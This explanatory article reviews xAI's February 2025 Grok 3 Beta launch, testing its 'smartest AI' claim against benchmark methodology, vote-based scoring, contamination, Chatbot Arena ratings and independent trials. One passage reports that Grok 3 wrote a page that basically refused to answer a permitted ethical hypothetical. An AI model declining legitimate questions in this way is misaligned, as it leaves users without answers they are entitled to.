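# xAI's Grok 3 Beta Launch of February 2025 and Its Capability Claims

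## What xAI announced in February 2025

Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company, xAI, presented Grok 3 in a livestream on 17 February 2025 and published a written announcement, *Grok 3 Beta* (2025), two days later. Grok 3 is a large language model, a program that has learned to produce text from an enormous amount of existing text. It powered the chatbot Grok, which was available on X (formerly Twitter), on the web and in a phone app. Musk began calling it the "smartest AI on Earth" before the livestream, Shein reported in *Grok 3 Launches Today* (2025).

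xAI started in 2023. It launched the first Grok that November and Grok 2 in August 2024. Musk gave its mission as understanding the universe, which in his view calls for a "maximally truth-seeking AI" even where the truth is politically incorrect, Deseret News (2025) reported. He had helped to start OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in 2015 and left its board in 2018. The week before the Grok 3 launch he led an unsolicited $97.4 billion bid for the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, and its board turned him down.

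xAI was a separate company then. It merged with SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, in early 2026 and took the name SpaceXAI that July, according to Moon (2026), in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*. In October Musk said that SpaceXAI would become SpaceXSI, as Chu reported in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive* (2026). The company has also replaced Grok 3 several times over, reaching Grok 4.7 in September 2026.

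### The field, and the order of events

Grok 3's most important rivals in February 2025 were reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. These were OpenAI's o1 and smaller o3-mini, R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and Google's experimental Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk’s xAI unveils Grok-3 with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2025) lists all four as competitors. Writing for CNN in *Elon Musk debuts Grok 3*, Duffy described xAI as pushing to keep pace with competitors' existing reasoning and search features.

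OpenAI had also announced the full o3, though the public could not use it yet. The test scores OpenAI had published for it were clearly above Grok 3's, according to Interconnects' *Grok 3 and an accelerating AI roadmap*. *go grok yourself*, a review on LessWrong, infers from the timing that Musk badly wanted to claim the top spot in the short gap before OpenAI released o3 and GPT-4.5. That is a guess about his motive, but it fits xAI's haste. Staff worked through the weekend, and the company released the model while still training it.

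Grok 3 came out later than Musk had predicted. In the summer of 2024 he said that xAI would train it on 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and that it should be out by the end of the year. It was still unreleased when TMTPost's *AI Giants Delay Release of Next-Generation Models* (2025) appeared on 3 January. Anthropic and Google were also late with their next models. Musk later said that xAI had finished the first and largest stage of training in early January, according to Gulf News' *Elon Musk’s xAI says ‘world’s smartest’ Grok 3 available for free*. Bloomberg's *Musk Says xAI’s ‘Scary Smart’ Next Model Chatbot Coming in Weeks* (2025) reports that on 13 February, four days before the launch, he told a summit in Dubai by video link that Grok 3 was at times "scary smart", that it outperformed everything released so far, and that it would be out within weeks.

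The livestream was due at 8 p.m. Pacific time on Monday 17 February. It was already Tuesday in Europe, which probably explains why some reports date the launch to the 18th. Viewers looked at a black screen for a good 20 minutes before it began, according to heise online's *xAI releases Grok 3*. Musk and three engineers then gave a presentation that lasted an hour, according to Thurrott, a technology news site. They showed charts of test results and had Grok 3 write code live for an animated spaceflight from Earth to Mars and back, and for a game that combined Tetris with Bejeweled. Musk warned that the release was "kind of a beta" with imperfections, and advised anyone who wanted a more polished version to wait perhaps a week, Axios reported in *Elon Musk unveils Grok 3 chatbot*.

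For two days, the livestream was almost the only source of information about Grok 3. On 19 February, xAI published a post describing the models, their scores and its plans, and on 20 February it opened Grok 3 to non-paying users.

### Pretraining, reinforcement learning and the Think button

xAI's claims about Grok 3 rest on three uses of computing power, and they are easy to run together.

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer runs an immense amount of text through the model, which repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one). An algorithm compares each prediction with the actual next token and slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the right answer more likely. The model picks up grammar, facts and considerable skill along the way because they all improve its predictions. After some further tuning for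 conversation, the model answers questions immediately.

Reinforcement learning starts from the pretrained model. The developer sets problems whose answers a computer can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known solution or code that has to pass a set of tests. The model writes out many attempts, a program scores them, and training makes the kind of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. Nobody has to write worked solutions for the model to copy. xAI says Grok 3 learned this way to backtrack from errors, simplify its steps and draw on knowledge from pretraining. The problems were mainly mathematics and coding, according to *Grok 3 Scales Up*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. *go grok yourself* quotes a commenter who thought the most interesting thing about the release was that practice on code and mathematics seemed to carry over to other subjects,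 including physics.

Test-time compute is the computation a model uses to answer a single question after training, when its parameters are fixed. A developer can increase it by having the model write longer reasoning before answering, or by running the same question many times, say 64, and taking the most common answer. Both methods tend to raise accuracy but add to the cost of every question, whereas the developer pays for a training run once. A reasoning model's test score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much computation went into each answer.

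xAI announced four variants: a large model, Grok 3, and a small one, Grok 3 mini, each with and without reasoning. The versions without reasoning replied at once. Engadget's *xAI launches Grok 3 AI, claiming it is capable of 'human reasoning'* described Grok 3 mini as quicker but less accurate, and xAI recommended the reasoning version of Grok 3 mini as a cheap option for technical problems that need little general knowledge. The reasoning versions were called "Grok 3 Reasoning Beta" and "Grok 3 mini Reasoning" on the livestream, but "Grok 3 (Think)" and "Grok 3 mini (Think)" in xAI's post. The post described them as two separate models, but it also referred to Grok 3 "with reasoning turned off", as if reasoning were a setting within a single model. The day after the livestream, Interconnects wrote that Grok 3 mini seemed to have been announced but not yet released.

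When users pressed the Think button, Grok 3 reasoned through the question in writing for a few seconds to several minutes, trying different approaches and checking its result before it answered. The main example in xAI's post was another hybrid game, a cross between Pong and Breakout, shown with about 200 lines of code. A further setting, Big Brain, was meant to use more computation on the hardest questions.

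Accounts differ on how much of the reasoning users could read. xAI wrote in its post that the mind of Grok 3 (Think) was "completely open" to inspection. But heise online reported after the livestream that at least part of the reasoning would stay hidden, and *Grok 3 Scales Up* also says the models showed some of it and obscured the rest. The reason was to prevent distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on another model's output. These two accounts suggest that "completely open" was an overstatement.

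xAI released Grok 3 as a beta. It was still training both sizes of the model and promised frequent updates, and Musk spoke of almost daily improvements. The published scores therefore apply to Grok 3 as it stood in mid-February, and a user in March may have been using a different version.

### Who could use it, and at what price

At the livestream, xAI offered access to Grok 3 through X Premium+, the most expensive subscription on X. Thurrott described Grok 3 as exclusive to that tier at launch, a step back from Grok 2, which had been free to everyone since December. The day after the livestream, X raised the US price of Premium+ from $22 to $40 a month. The subscription had cost $16 until December, so the new price was 2.5 times what it had been about three months earlier, according to figures in TheWrap's *X Increases Subscription Price 82% After Grok 3 Launch*. An annual subscription cost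 $395, according to Neowin's *X almost doubles its Premium+ pricing following Grok 3 launch*. X seemed unsure of the price for a while, and 9to5Mac's *X Premium+ subscription doubled, though company is confused about its own pricing* gave it as $50.

xAI also planned a separate subscription, SuperGrok, for people who wanted Grok on the web or in its own app without the rest of X. VentureBeat gave the price as $30 a month, which made it cheaper than the X bundle. In the European Union and the United Kingdom the standalone app was not available at all yet. Software developers would have to wait some weeks for an API, the interface through which other programs can call a model.

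The post of 19 February describes access differently. xAI opened Grok 3 to subscribers of both Premium+ and the cheaper Premium tier, but kept Think and DeepSearch (its new web research tool) for Premium+. It added that Grok 3's capabilities were coming to all users, with usage limits, and did not mention SuperGrok. The most likely explanation is that xAI widened access in the two days between. But the post is also inconsistent, because xAI wrote near the top that Grok 3 would reach users "in the coming days" and near the end that it was "now available".

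A day later, on 20 February, Musk announced that Grok 3 was free to all "for a short time", which left little difference between subscribers and other users. xAI said the offer would last "until our servers melt", and never ended it. Free users also got Think and DeepSearch. Subscribers kept higher limits and earlier access to new features such as voice, according to Engadget's *xAI's Grok 3 is available for free to everyone*.

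Because of the slow start, few people could check the claim that Grok 3 was the smartest AI when that claim was getting most of its attention. *go grok yourself* mentions a Twitter poll in which the vast majority of respondents had not used Grok 3.

### The argument for "smartest AI on Earth"

Neither Musk nor xAI set the case out as a formal argument. The livestream and the post do contain one between them, though, and it has four premises:

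1. Grok 3 gets the top scores on standard tests of mathematics, science and programming, against the leading models of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek.
2. People prefer its answers. An early version, under the codename "chocolate", came first on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare the answers of two unnamed models and vote for one. It led overall and in every category.
3. xAI trained it with ten times the computing power of earlier leading models (on the livestream, ten times that of Grok 2).
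4. It already works as a research agent. DeepSearch looks things up on the web and on X, weighs conflicting accounts and writes a report.

Test scores and user votes are the direct evidence of a model's capability, and leading on both is stronger evidence than leading on one. Test questions have right answers but cover narrow subjects, while users can ask whatever they like but have only their own judgement to guide their votes.

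Computing power was a possible explanation for Grok 3's scores rather than evidence of ability in itself. Researchers had found that language models improve fairly predictably as developers use more computation to train them, a pattern known as scaling laws. By that winter, some people suspected that the pattern was ending, and TMTPost had raised this as a possible reason for delays across the industry. If the pattern still held, a model with ten times the compute should perform better, and xAI could present its scores as the expected result of a much larger effort. With DeepSearch, xAI extended its case from answering exam questions to doing practical tasks.

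The conclusion is broader than Musk's claim in Dubai, which compared Grok 3 with models already released. "On Earth" also covers models that companies had built but not yet released, including the full o3.

xAI's best case adds speed to all this. The team opened the livestream with it: xAI had begun only in 2023, while its competitors had been at work since before 2019. It had needed just 92 days to scale up Colossus, its computing cluster in Memphis, Tennessee, for the new model, according to Built In's *Elon Musk’s New Grok 3 Model Just Launched*. Outsiders were impressed by this above all. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher who had early access, called the pace at which xAI had come near the state of the art "unprecedented", in remarks that Willison quotes in *Andrej Karpathy's initial impressions of Grok 3* (2025). Karpathy counted about one year from a standing start and Interconnects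 about 19 months from incorporation. On any count it was under two years.

heise online was less taken with the comparison. The basic technology was no longer new even in 2019, and a company with enough money can now follow a known route quickly. There is something in that, but money does not seem to have been the whole of it. An xAI engineer told a staff meeting, in a transcript published as *Elon Musk Reveals xAI's Insane Supercluster & SpaceX Moon Mission Secrets* (2026), that the training software for Grok 3 stopped working properly at around 30,000 chips. The team had to rewrite almost half of it to reach 100,000, with perhaps 15 people on pretraining in all. This was a recruiting pitch, so some polish is likely.

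Musk told the same meeting that for a technology company "what matters is not the position at any point in time" but its velocity and acceleration. xAI had a strong case on that measure in February 2025, but rapid progress cannot establish the claim "Smartest AI on Earth", which is about current position.

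## Test scores from one attempt and from a vote of 64

xAI's claim to the top test scores rested mainly on three benchmarks, fixed sets of questions that developers use to compare models.

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a contest for high-school students who did very well in an earlier round. There are two papers a year, each with 15 questions of increasing difficulty whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. The median entrant gets four to six questions right, according to Vals AI's *AIME Benchmark*. GPQA Diamond consists of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. For each question, the expert checkers answered correctly, while at most one in three non-experts did, according to Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*. LiveCodeBench collects recent problems from programming contests and checks whether a model's code solves them. xAI used problems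 dated between 1 October 2024 and 1 February 2025.

### Two ways of scoring

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question correctly on one try and wrongly on the next. A single-attempt score (pass@1) is the share of questions it gets right in one try, usually averaged over several runs. A majority-vote score (cons@64) is the share it gets right when only its most common answer from 64 tries counts.

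Suppose the right answer to a question comes up in 40% of tries, and the other 60% are spread evenly over a dozen wrong answers. In 64 tries the right answer gets about 26 votes and each wrong one about three, so the right answer almost always wins. Voting raises the average score on that question from 0.4 of a mark to nearly a full mark. If instead one wrong answer comes up in 50% of tries and the right answer in 30%, the wrong answer wins by about 32 votes to 19 on average. The right answer then comes out ahead only about 3% of the time, so voting lowers the average score from 0.3 of a mark to about 0.03.

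So voting removes random errors but makes consistent ones more likely to be the final answer. It tends to help on AIME, where an arithmetic slip can produce any of a thousand numbers. A multiple-choice test has few wrong options, so wrong attempts are more likely to agree. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gives both kinds of score for o1. Voting raised it from 74.4% to 83.3% on AIME 2024, but only from 77.3% to 78.0% on GPQA Diamond, and on the biology questions it fell slightly, from 69.2% to 68.4%. With 1,000 attempts per question and a trained scoring program to choose among them, the same o1 model reached 93% on AIME.

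### The dispute over AIME 2025

xAI's best-known score was 93.3% for Grok 3 (Think) on the 2025 AIME, or 28 questions out of 30. In its post xAI labelled this as cons@64, its "highest level of test-time compute". The single-attempt scores were a good deal lower. Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* gives these figures:

| Model | Single attempt | Vote of 64 |
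|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 (Think) | 77.3% | 93.3% |
| Grok 3 mini (Think) | 82% | 90.8% |
| OpenAI o3-mini-high | 86.6% | none shown |

The last row shows o3-mini-high, which is o3-mini at its highest effort setting. Its score came from MathArena, an academic project that tests models on new mathematics contests soon after they take place. Grok 3 came first only when its score from a vote of 64 was compared with o3-mini-high's score from a single attempt. On single attempts, Grok 3 scored below both o3-mini-high and the smaller Grok 3 mini.

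A user on X noticed the problem on 18 February, writing that if the pale part of xAI's bars was a gain from repeated tries, then Grok 3 was really at about the level of o1 and xAI was about nine months behind OpenAI. Two days later, Boris Power of OpenAI complained about the incentives for the Grok team to "cheat and deceive in evals" and wrote that o3-mini was better in every test. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied, "Completely wrong. We just used the same method you guys used". LatestLY's *Grok 3 Benchmarks Misleading* (2025) reproduces the exchange.

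Babuschkin was right about the method. OpenAI's charts for o1 showed single attempts as solid bars and a vote of 64 as a shaded extension, and its o3-mini charts used the same shading. Readers commonly missed what the shading meant, according to Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3*. But as Data Phoenix points out, OpenAI used the shading to show that o3-mini-high on a single attempt beat o1 even when o1 had a vote. xAI instead gave the advantage of a vote to the new model it was selling.

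Power overstated his case too, at least if he meant the whole Grok 3 family. xAI's *Grok 3 Scales Up* reports that Grok 3 mini in its usual mode beat o3-mini-high on AIME 2024, GPQA and LiveCodeBench.

Scores from single attempts are not evenly comparable either, because a high effort setting also adds test-time compute. At least one participant in the argument thought OpenAI's use of this extra compute deserved more scrutiny. Interconnects had noted the day after the livestream that nobody outside xAI could tell how much compute each score in the charts had required.

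Later prices give a rough estimate of the cost of a vote of 64. Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *MathArena*, put the average cost of one run through a contest at $0.34 for Grok 3 mini, $1.92 for o3-mini-high and $24.06 for o1 at medium effort. At those prices, a vote of 64 by Grok 3 mini would cost about $22, which is about 11 times the cost of one run of o3-mini-high and slightly less than the cost of one run of o1.

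For someone using Grok, the single-attempt score was probably the better guide, since xAI's description of Think did not mention 64 parallel attempts.

The other headline scores for Grok 3 (Think) were 84.6% on GPQA and 79.4% on LiveCodeBench. xAI's post lists them right after the AIME score, but without the cons@64 label. They were not ordinary single-attempt scores, since *Grok 3 Scales Up* describes the models as using "a large but unspecified amount of computation" for these results. They most likely came from a vote of 64. On LiveCodeBench, a vote would need a rule for deciding which programs count as the same answer, because two correct programs rarely match line for line, and xAI's post did not give one.

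### How little 30 questions can settle

Even when AIME scores are computed the same way, they are imprecise because the test is very small. If a model has probability p of answering an AIME question correctly, the standard error of its score on n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n). With p at 0.8 and n at 30, the standard error is about 7 percentage points. A model with a long-run average of 80% on AIME questions could easily score 73% one year and 87% the next.

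xAI advertised a lead of two questions over o3-mini-high, 28 to 26. On single attempts, its model trailed by 9.3 points, or just under three questions. If the two models had been tested on different questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores would have been about 10 points. The true uncertainty is smaller because they were tested on the same questions, and models tend to fail on the same hard ones. It is still too large to tell from this test alone which model was better at mathematics.

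Balunovic and colleagues ask each question four times, which reduces the random variation in a model's score on those 30 questions but does not add any new ones. Their 95% interval for o3-mini-high, 86.7% plus or minus 6.1 points, treats all 120 answers as independent, so it is probably too narrow to show how the model would do on other contest questions.

### Questions the models may have seen

A test score also loses its meaning if the questions and answers were in the training data, a problem called contamination. AIME 2025 was a good choice for avoiding this because students took its two exams on 6 and 12 February, after xAI had finished pretraining Grok 3 and only days before the livestream. xAI was still training the models, but Balunovic and colleagues argue that developers need much longer than a few days to work new material into a model.

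Although the test was new, the same researchers found similar versions of 8 of its 30 questions on the web. One asked for which number bases b the number b + 7 divides 9b + 7, and a version of it was already on Quora. Most of the eight were easier questions, and the researchers do not think the overlap affected the overall results.

The 2024 AIME questions had been online for a year. Balunovic and colleagues compared each model's results in the two years with those of human entrants at the same percentile, which allows for one year's questions being harder. Many models did 10 to 20 points better on the 2024 questions than the human results would predict. The gap was much smaller on HMMT, a less prominent student contest, as one would expect if the AIME questions had appeared in training data more often. Vals AI also called the better results on the older questions "suspicious".

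MathArena's evidence should carry more weight than Lemmata's early *AI did well on the 2025 AIME* (2025), which found performance in line with 2024 and eased some worries about contamination. Lemmata had only the 15 questions from the first 2025 exam, while MathArena covers both exams and corrects for difficulty.

This matters for Grok 3 mini's 95.8% on AIME 2024, the highest score in xAI's post. On a 30-question test, that is 28.75 questions, so xAI presumably averaged several votes. The same model's best score on the 2025 papers was 90.8%. The five-point drop is one and a half questions and could easily be chance. Nothing in these scores suggests that memorised answers produced most of the 95.8%. Still, 90.8% is the safer figure, and xAI chose to quote 95.8% in its text.

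LiveCodeBench avoids contamination by using recent problems, but this works only if they were published after the model was trained. The problems xAI selected start in October 2024, about three months before it finished pretraining Grok 3, so some of the earlier ones could have been in the training data.

### Grok 3 without Think

xAI also published scores for the models with reasoning turned off, against Gemini 2.0, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table gives the best score by any of those four; xAI left some of their cells blank.

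| Test | Subject | Grok 3 | Grok 3 mini | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Contest mathematics | 52.2% | 39.7% | 39.2% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 75.4% | 66.2% | 65.0% |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 57.0% | 41.5% | 40.2% |
| MMLU-Pro | General academic knowledge | 79.9% | 78.9% | 79.1% |
| LOFT (128k) | Finding information in long texts | 83.3% | 83.1% | 78.0% |
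| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 43.6% | 21.7% | 44.3% |
| MMMU | Understanding images | 73.2% | 69.4% | 72.7% |
| EgoSchema | Understanding video | 74.5% | 74.3% | 72.2% |

Grok 3 leads on seven of the eight rows and narrowly trails Gemini 2.0 on SimpleQA. It is 10 to 17 points ahead in mathematics, science and programming, but less than a point ahead on MMLU-Pro and MMMU, which is too small a lead to mean much.

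Grok 3 mini almost matches Grok 3 on MMLU-Pro and LOFT but gets only half as many SimpleQA questions right. SimpleQA mostly tests whether a model has stored a particular fact, and a small model has less room for facts. This fits xAI's advice to keep Grok 3 mini for technical problems.

This table supports xAI's claims better than the AIME chart does, because it shows large leads in science and programming over the models most people were using at the time.

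### The tests and the rival that xAI left out

xAI showed only four evaluations of its language models on the livestream. Interconnects noted that DeepSeek's R1 and Google's Gemini Thinking had each been released with 10 to 20, and that companies often pick tests that flatter their models. According to Interconnects, Grok 3 very probably did not lead in every category, though there was a slim chance that xAI had been in too much of a hurry to run the other tests. The post of 19 February included more tests, which lends some support to the idea that xAI had been rushed.

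xAI's post still left considerable gaps in its test results. It has no Grok 3 score on SWE-bench Verified (practical software tasks), Codeforces (competitive programming) or FrontierMath (very hard mathematics). The Express Tribune's *OpenAI unveils new o3 models for diverse tasks* reports that OpenAI gave results on all three when it announced o3 in December 2024.

xAI also left out o3 itself. OpenAI had announced 96.7% for it on AIME 2024 and 87.7% on GPQA Diamond. The best scores xAI could offer were Grok 3 mini's 95.8% and Grok 3's 84.6%, both probably with the help of voting. xAI had a reasonable excuse, since o3 was unreleased and OpenAI had done the testing itself.

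Later events made the excuse look more reasonable. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*, reported that the o3 OpenAI released in April 2025 scored lower on FrontierMath than the company had originally stated. A later OpenAI chart showed it scoring 83.3% on GPQA Diamond, more than four points below the announced score and about level with Grok 3's best. But nobody could have known this in February, and Musk's "on Earth" claim also covered unreleased models.

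### Results from outside xAI

Once xAI had opened its API, other people could run the tests themselves. Balunovic and colleagues measured Grok 3 mini at 81.7% on single attempts at AIME 2025, almost exactly xAI's own 82%, but below o3-mini-high at 86.7% and the released o3 at 89.2%. On HMMT, Grok 3 mini scored higher than o3-mini-high, 74.2% to 67.5%. The comparison slightly favours Grok 3 mini, which reached the API well after both contests, whereas OpenAI had released o3-mini before them. Even so, the HMMT result is evidence against o3-mini being better on every test.

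MathArena's results do not include Grok 3 (Think), the model at the centre of the dispute. Its scores of 93.3% and 77.3% still come only from xAI's own testing.

Vals AI measured 74.2% for Grok 3 on GPQA Diamond. It does not list Grok 3 as a reasoning model, so the comparable xAI figure is probably the 75.4% without Think, which is close. Vals AI also confirmed Grok 3's large lead over older non-reasoning models, measuring 59.3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 53.8% for GPT-4o in the same series.

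Grok 3 mini scored 79.3% on GPQA Diamond, against 75.5% for o3-mini. The test has 198 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 3 points, and the gap could be due to chance. Epoch AI's *Grok-3 mini* gives the model a lower score of 76%, along with 78% on a mock AIME.

xAI's single-attempt scores therefore look honest wherever outsiders could check them. Its next model fits the same pattern. Epoch AI compared developers' own GPQA scores with independent runs, and Grok 4's were 87.5% and 87%, with no evidence that any of the developers had used voting to inflate their results. The presentation was again the weaker part. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities*, which xAI commissioned, objected to launch charts that let Grok 4 write and run code on AIME, a contest that students do by hand.

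The benchmarks no longer separate the leading models. The top score on Artificial Analysis' *AIME 2025 Benchmark* is 99.0%, and Vals AI had retired GPQA Diamond by September 2026, with the best model scoring above 95%.

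## User votes, early trials and the tenfold compute claim

xAI's second argument was Grok 3's place at the top of Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two unnamed models' answers or declare a tie.

### From votes to ratings

LMArena, which runs the site, ranks AI models using the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method also used for sports and online games, because simply counting wins would overrate a model that had faced weak opponents. Each AI model gets a strength score, and the difference between two scores sets the probability that users prefer one model to the other. A program finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. Two models can be compared even if they have never met, as long as a chain of common opponents links them. LMArena then converts the scores to a scale like that of chess ratings. xAI called its result an "Elo score", after the chess system, but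 LMArena had switched from Elo to Bradley–Terry in December 2023, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025).

If one model's rating is d points above another's, its expected share of the votes between them is 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)). Equal ratings give 50%, a lead of 100 points gives 64%, and a lead of 400 points gives 91%.

The early version of Grok 3 that xAI had entered as "chocolate" scored 1402 at launch, against 1385 for the next model. The formula gives 0.524 for d = 17, so users would pick chocolate in about 52 of every 100 votes between the two. The day after the livestream, Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, estimated that a model with a 20-point lead wins about 51% of match-ups (the formula gives nearly 53%). He thought such a lead was far from showing that a model is more intelligent in an absolute sense.

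A margin that small also takes many votes to establish. If the two models had been compared only with each other, it would take about 1,700 votes for a 52.4% share to be two standard errors above 50%. LMArena accounts for each rating's margin of error when it ranks models.

Grok 3's lead in every category is not much stronger evidence than its overall lead, because categories such as mathematics, coding and longer queries are largely subsets of the same votes. Interconnects noted that Gemini 2.0 Pro had also launched at the top of every category a few weeks earlier.

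### What the votes reward

Users who ask hard questions often cannot tell which answer is correct, and may vote based on length, layout or tone instead. The Arena's Style Control category adjusts the ratings for length and formatting. Grok 3 led there too, so its lead was probably not due to presentation alone.

Willingness to answer is harder to rule out. Lambert wrote that the Arena favours models that rarely refuse requests, though nobody knows by how much. He cited Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which ranked low for such a useful model, and expected voters to like the "based" (roughly, unapologetic) model xAI said it wanted to build. He also asked how many points a developer might gain by not caring about safety at all, but thought it was too early to say whether that had helped Grok 3.

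The questions also aren't a fair sample of what people want from a chatbot. Singh and colleagues say that the users lean towards software developers and that prompts are limited to 12,000 characters. They cite a released set of 33,000 conversations that includes dozens of questions about Star Trek and none about Chaucer.

A developer can also train for this audience. The same researchers trained three copies of a small model with 0%, 30% and 70% of the data drawn from Arena conversations. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, the win rate against a fixed opponent rose with the share of Arena data, from 23.5% to 42.7% to 49.9%, while scores on a general knowledge test fell slightly. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that an AI judge marks ArenaHard, so the result does not show what would happen with human votes. The objection is reasonable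 with regard to the size of the effect. There is no direct evidence that xAI trained Grok 3 this way.

### Private testing, and how much of it xAI did

*The Leaderboard Illusion* mainly charges that some developers enter many private versions of a model and publish only the best. Ratings contain random error, so the highest of several is too high on average, even if the versions are identical. If each rating has a standard error of 10 points, the best of ten identical entries will score on average about 15 points above its true level, which is almost all of Grok 3's lead.

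Singh and colleagues tested this by entering the same model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, a 17-point gap that equals Grok 3's lead over the next model. LMArena replied that the margins of error overlapped and that the difference was ordinary noise. The difference was noise, but the same caution applies to Grok 3's lead. Chocolate had probably collected more votes than these test entries, which would make its rating more reliable.

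The two sides disagree widely about the size of the benefit. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. LMArena puts the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical critique of the simulation, attributes its result to the spread of ratings the researchers assumed. LMArena's argument is stronger on this point, at least for identical versions. When the versions differ, a developer can gain more by choosing the one Arena users like best, which LMArena considers a legitimate use of the site.

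To find out which companies were testing models privately, Singh and colleagues sampled 5,864 match-ups between January and March 2025 and asked the models to identify themselves. They found 27 private models from Meta, 10 from Google and one from xAI. The xAI model, listed as "anonymous-test", identified itself as Grok. Its recorded activity peaked on 28 February, 11 days after the launch, so it was more likely a candidate for a later version than an alternative to chocolate.

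The count of one is a minimum, because the researchers could not identify 14 other private models and collected nothing from before January. Chocolate is missing from their list, perhaps because LMArena had by then published it as "early-grok-3". LMArena wrote that Cohere, where Singh and several other researchers work, had nine pre-release tests in 2025, two to three times as many as "labs like xAI/OpenAI". That implies three or four for xAI. By LMArena's estimate of the effect, so few tests could have added only a few points by luck.

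Willison was disappointed that LMArena's first replies did not address the incentive to enter dozens of models and quietly drop those that scored poorly. His criticism is fair, but it applies much more to Meta than to xAI. Grok 3's first place was probably genuine, though its lead was narrow, and GPT-4.5 joined it at the top of the leaderboard on 4 March.

### Two hours with Grok 3

Andrej Karpathy spent about two hours testing Grok 3 on tasks he also used on other models. His main results follow.

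| Task | Without Think | With Think |
|---|---|---|
| Count the Ls in "LOLLAPALOOZA" | Failed | Passed |
| Compare 9.11 with 9.9 | Failed | Passed |
| Estimate the computation used to train GPT-2 from its paper | Failed | Passed |
| Work out how many sisters Sally has | Passed | Not reported |
| Answer a question based on the board game Settlers of Catan | Not reported | Passed |
| Solve tic-tac-toe positions | Not reported | Passed |
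| Invent three tricky tic-tac-toe positions | Not reported | Failed |
| Decode a message hidden in an emoji | Not reported | Failed |

Think mode corrected the answer in all three cases where Karpathy reported both modes. The GPT-2 question was the most demanding. The GPT-2 paper does not give the number of tokens, so the model had to estimate it from the size of the text, combine it with the number of parameters and do the arithmetic. OpenAI's o1-pro, which cost $200 a month, got this wrong and also failed to invent the tic-tac-toe positions. Grok 3 decoded none of the message hidden in the emoji, even with a strong hint in the form of code, while DeepSeek's R1 had once decoded part of it.

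Karpathy concluded that Grok 3 with Think was "somewhere around" o1-pro's level and slightly better than R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. He liked that it attempted the unproved Riemann hypothesis, while o1-pro and Claude gave up at once. He saw no clear improvement in its humour and found it too sensitive about ethical questions. When asked whether misgendering someone could be justified if it saved a million lives, it wrote a page that basically refused to answer. This refusal doesn't fit well with the idea that Grok 3 won votes by answering anything.

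Karpathy acknowledged that this was a small test, warning that models may answer differently each time and that proper evaluations would take days or weeks. But he picked the tasks himself and reported the failures, so the trial is a useful check on what xAI chose to present.

Other experienced users came to similar conclusions. Lambert found Karpathy's summary close to his own view, though perhaps slightly generous, and called Grok 3 state of the art on some important benchmarks among models people could use. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who writes about AI, thought it was "right at expectations", with no breakthrough in approach but major gains from scaling up very fast. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes an AI newsletter, wrote that Grok 3 had fallen short of Musk's hype, as he had guessed before the launch, but had beaten his own expectations and the market's. He said the early reports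 described a very good model that was mostly not the best tool for the job, and he did not think xAI had quite caught up.

The four favourable reviewers put Grok 3 level with the leading models or just behind them.

### DeepSearch

An agent such as DeepSearch searches, reads the results, reasons about what is missing or contradictory, and searches again before writing a report, whereas a chatbot with a search function can run one query and summarise the results. xAI wrote that its models had learned to look for missing context and adjust their approach in response to feedback, using the internet and tools for running code. The company's sample questions included what an investment in Tesla in 2011 would be worth and how users of X were reacting to Grok 3.

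Karpathy found DeepSearch good at questions whose answers were probably in articles on the web, such as why Palantir's shares were rising. He judged it about equal to the research tool from Perplexity, an AI search company, but less thorough and reliable than OpenAI's Deep Research. DeepSearch sometimes produced web addresses that did not exist, and it made uncited factual statements that he thought were wrong. It also tended not to cite posts on X unless he asked, although access to X was one of its selling points. OpenAI's tool was imperfect too, and both left xAI out when he asked about the major language-model labs.

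Another early user, Roy Watts, asked all three tools for health-technology events in New York that March. Grok 3 came last. It consulted about 110 sources and presented its results very well, but it missed most of the events the others found. One query proves little, but the result is consistent with Karpathy's ranking. DeepSearch was a competent new tool, but OpenAI already had a better one.

### Three different claims about "ten times"

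At the launch, people often ran together three claims:

- Musk said on the livestream that xAI had trained Grok 3 with ten times the compute of Grok 2.
- xAI wrote two days later that it had used "10x the compute of previous state-of-the-art models".
- Musk also called Grok 3 "an order of magnitude more capable" than Grok 2.

The first two concern training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Outsiders can estimate it by multiplying the number of chips, their peak speed, the fraction of that speed achieved in practice (utilisation) and the running time. An Nvidia H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 of them do 4 × 10¹⁹ a second, or about 3.5 × 10²⁴ a day. A run of 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP would then take 133 days, or 178 days at 30% utilisation, so a modest error in one input changes the estimate considerably.

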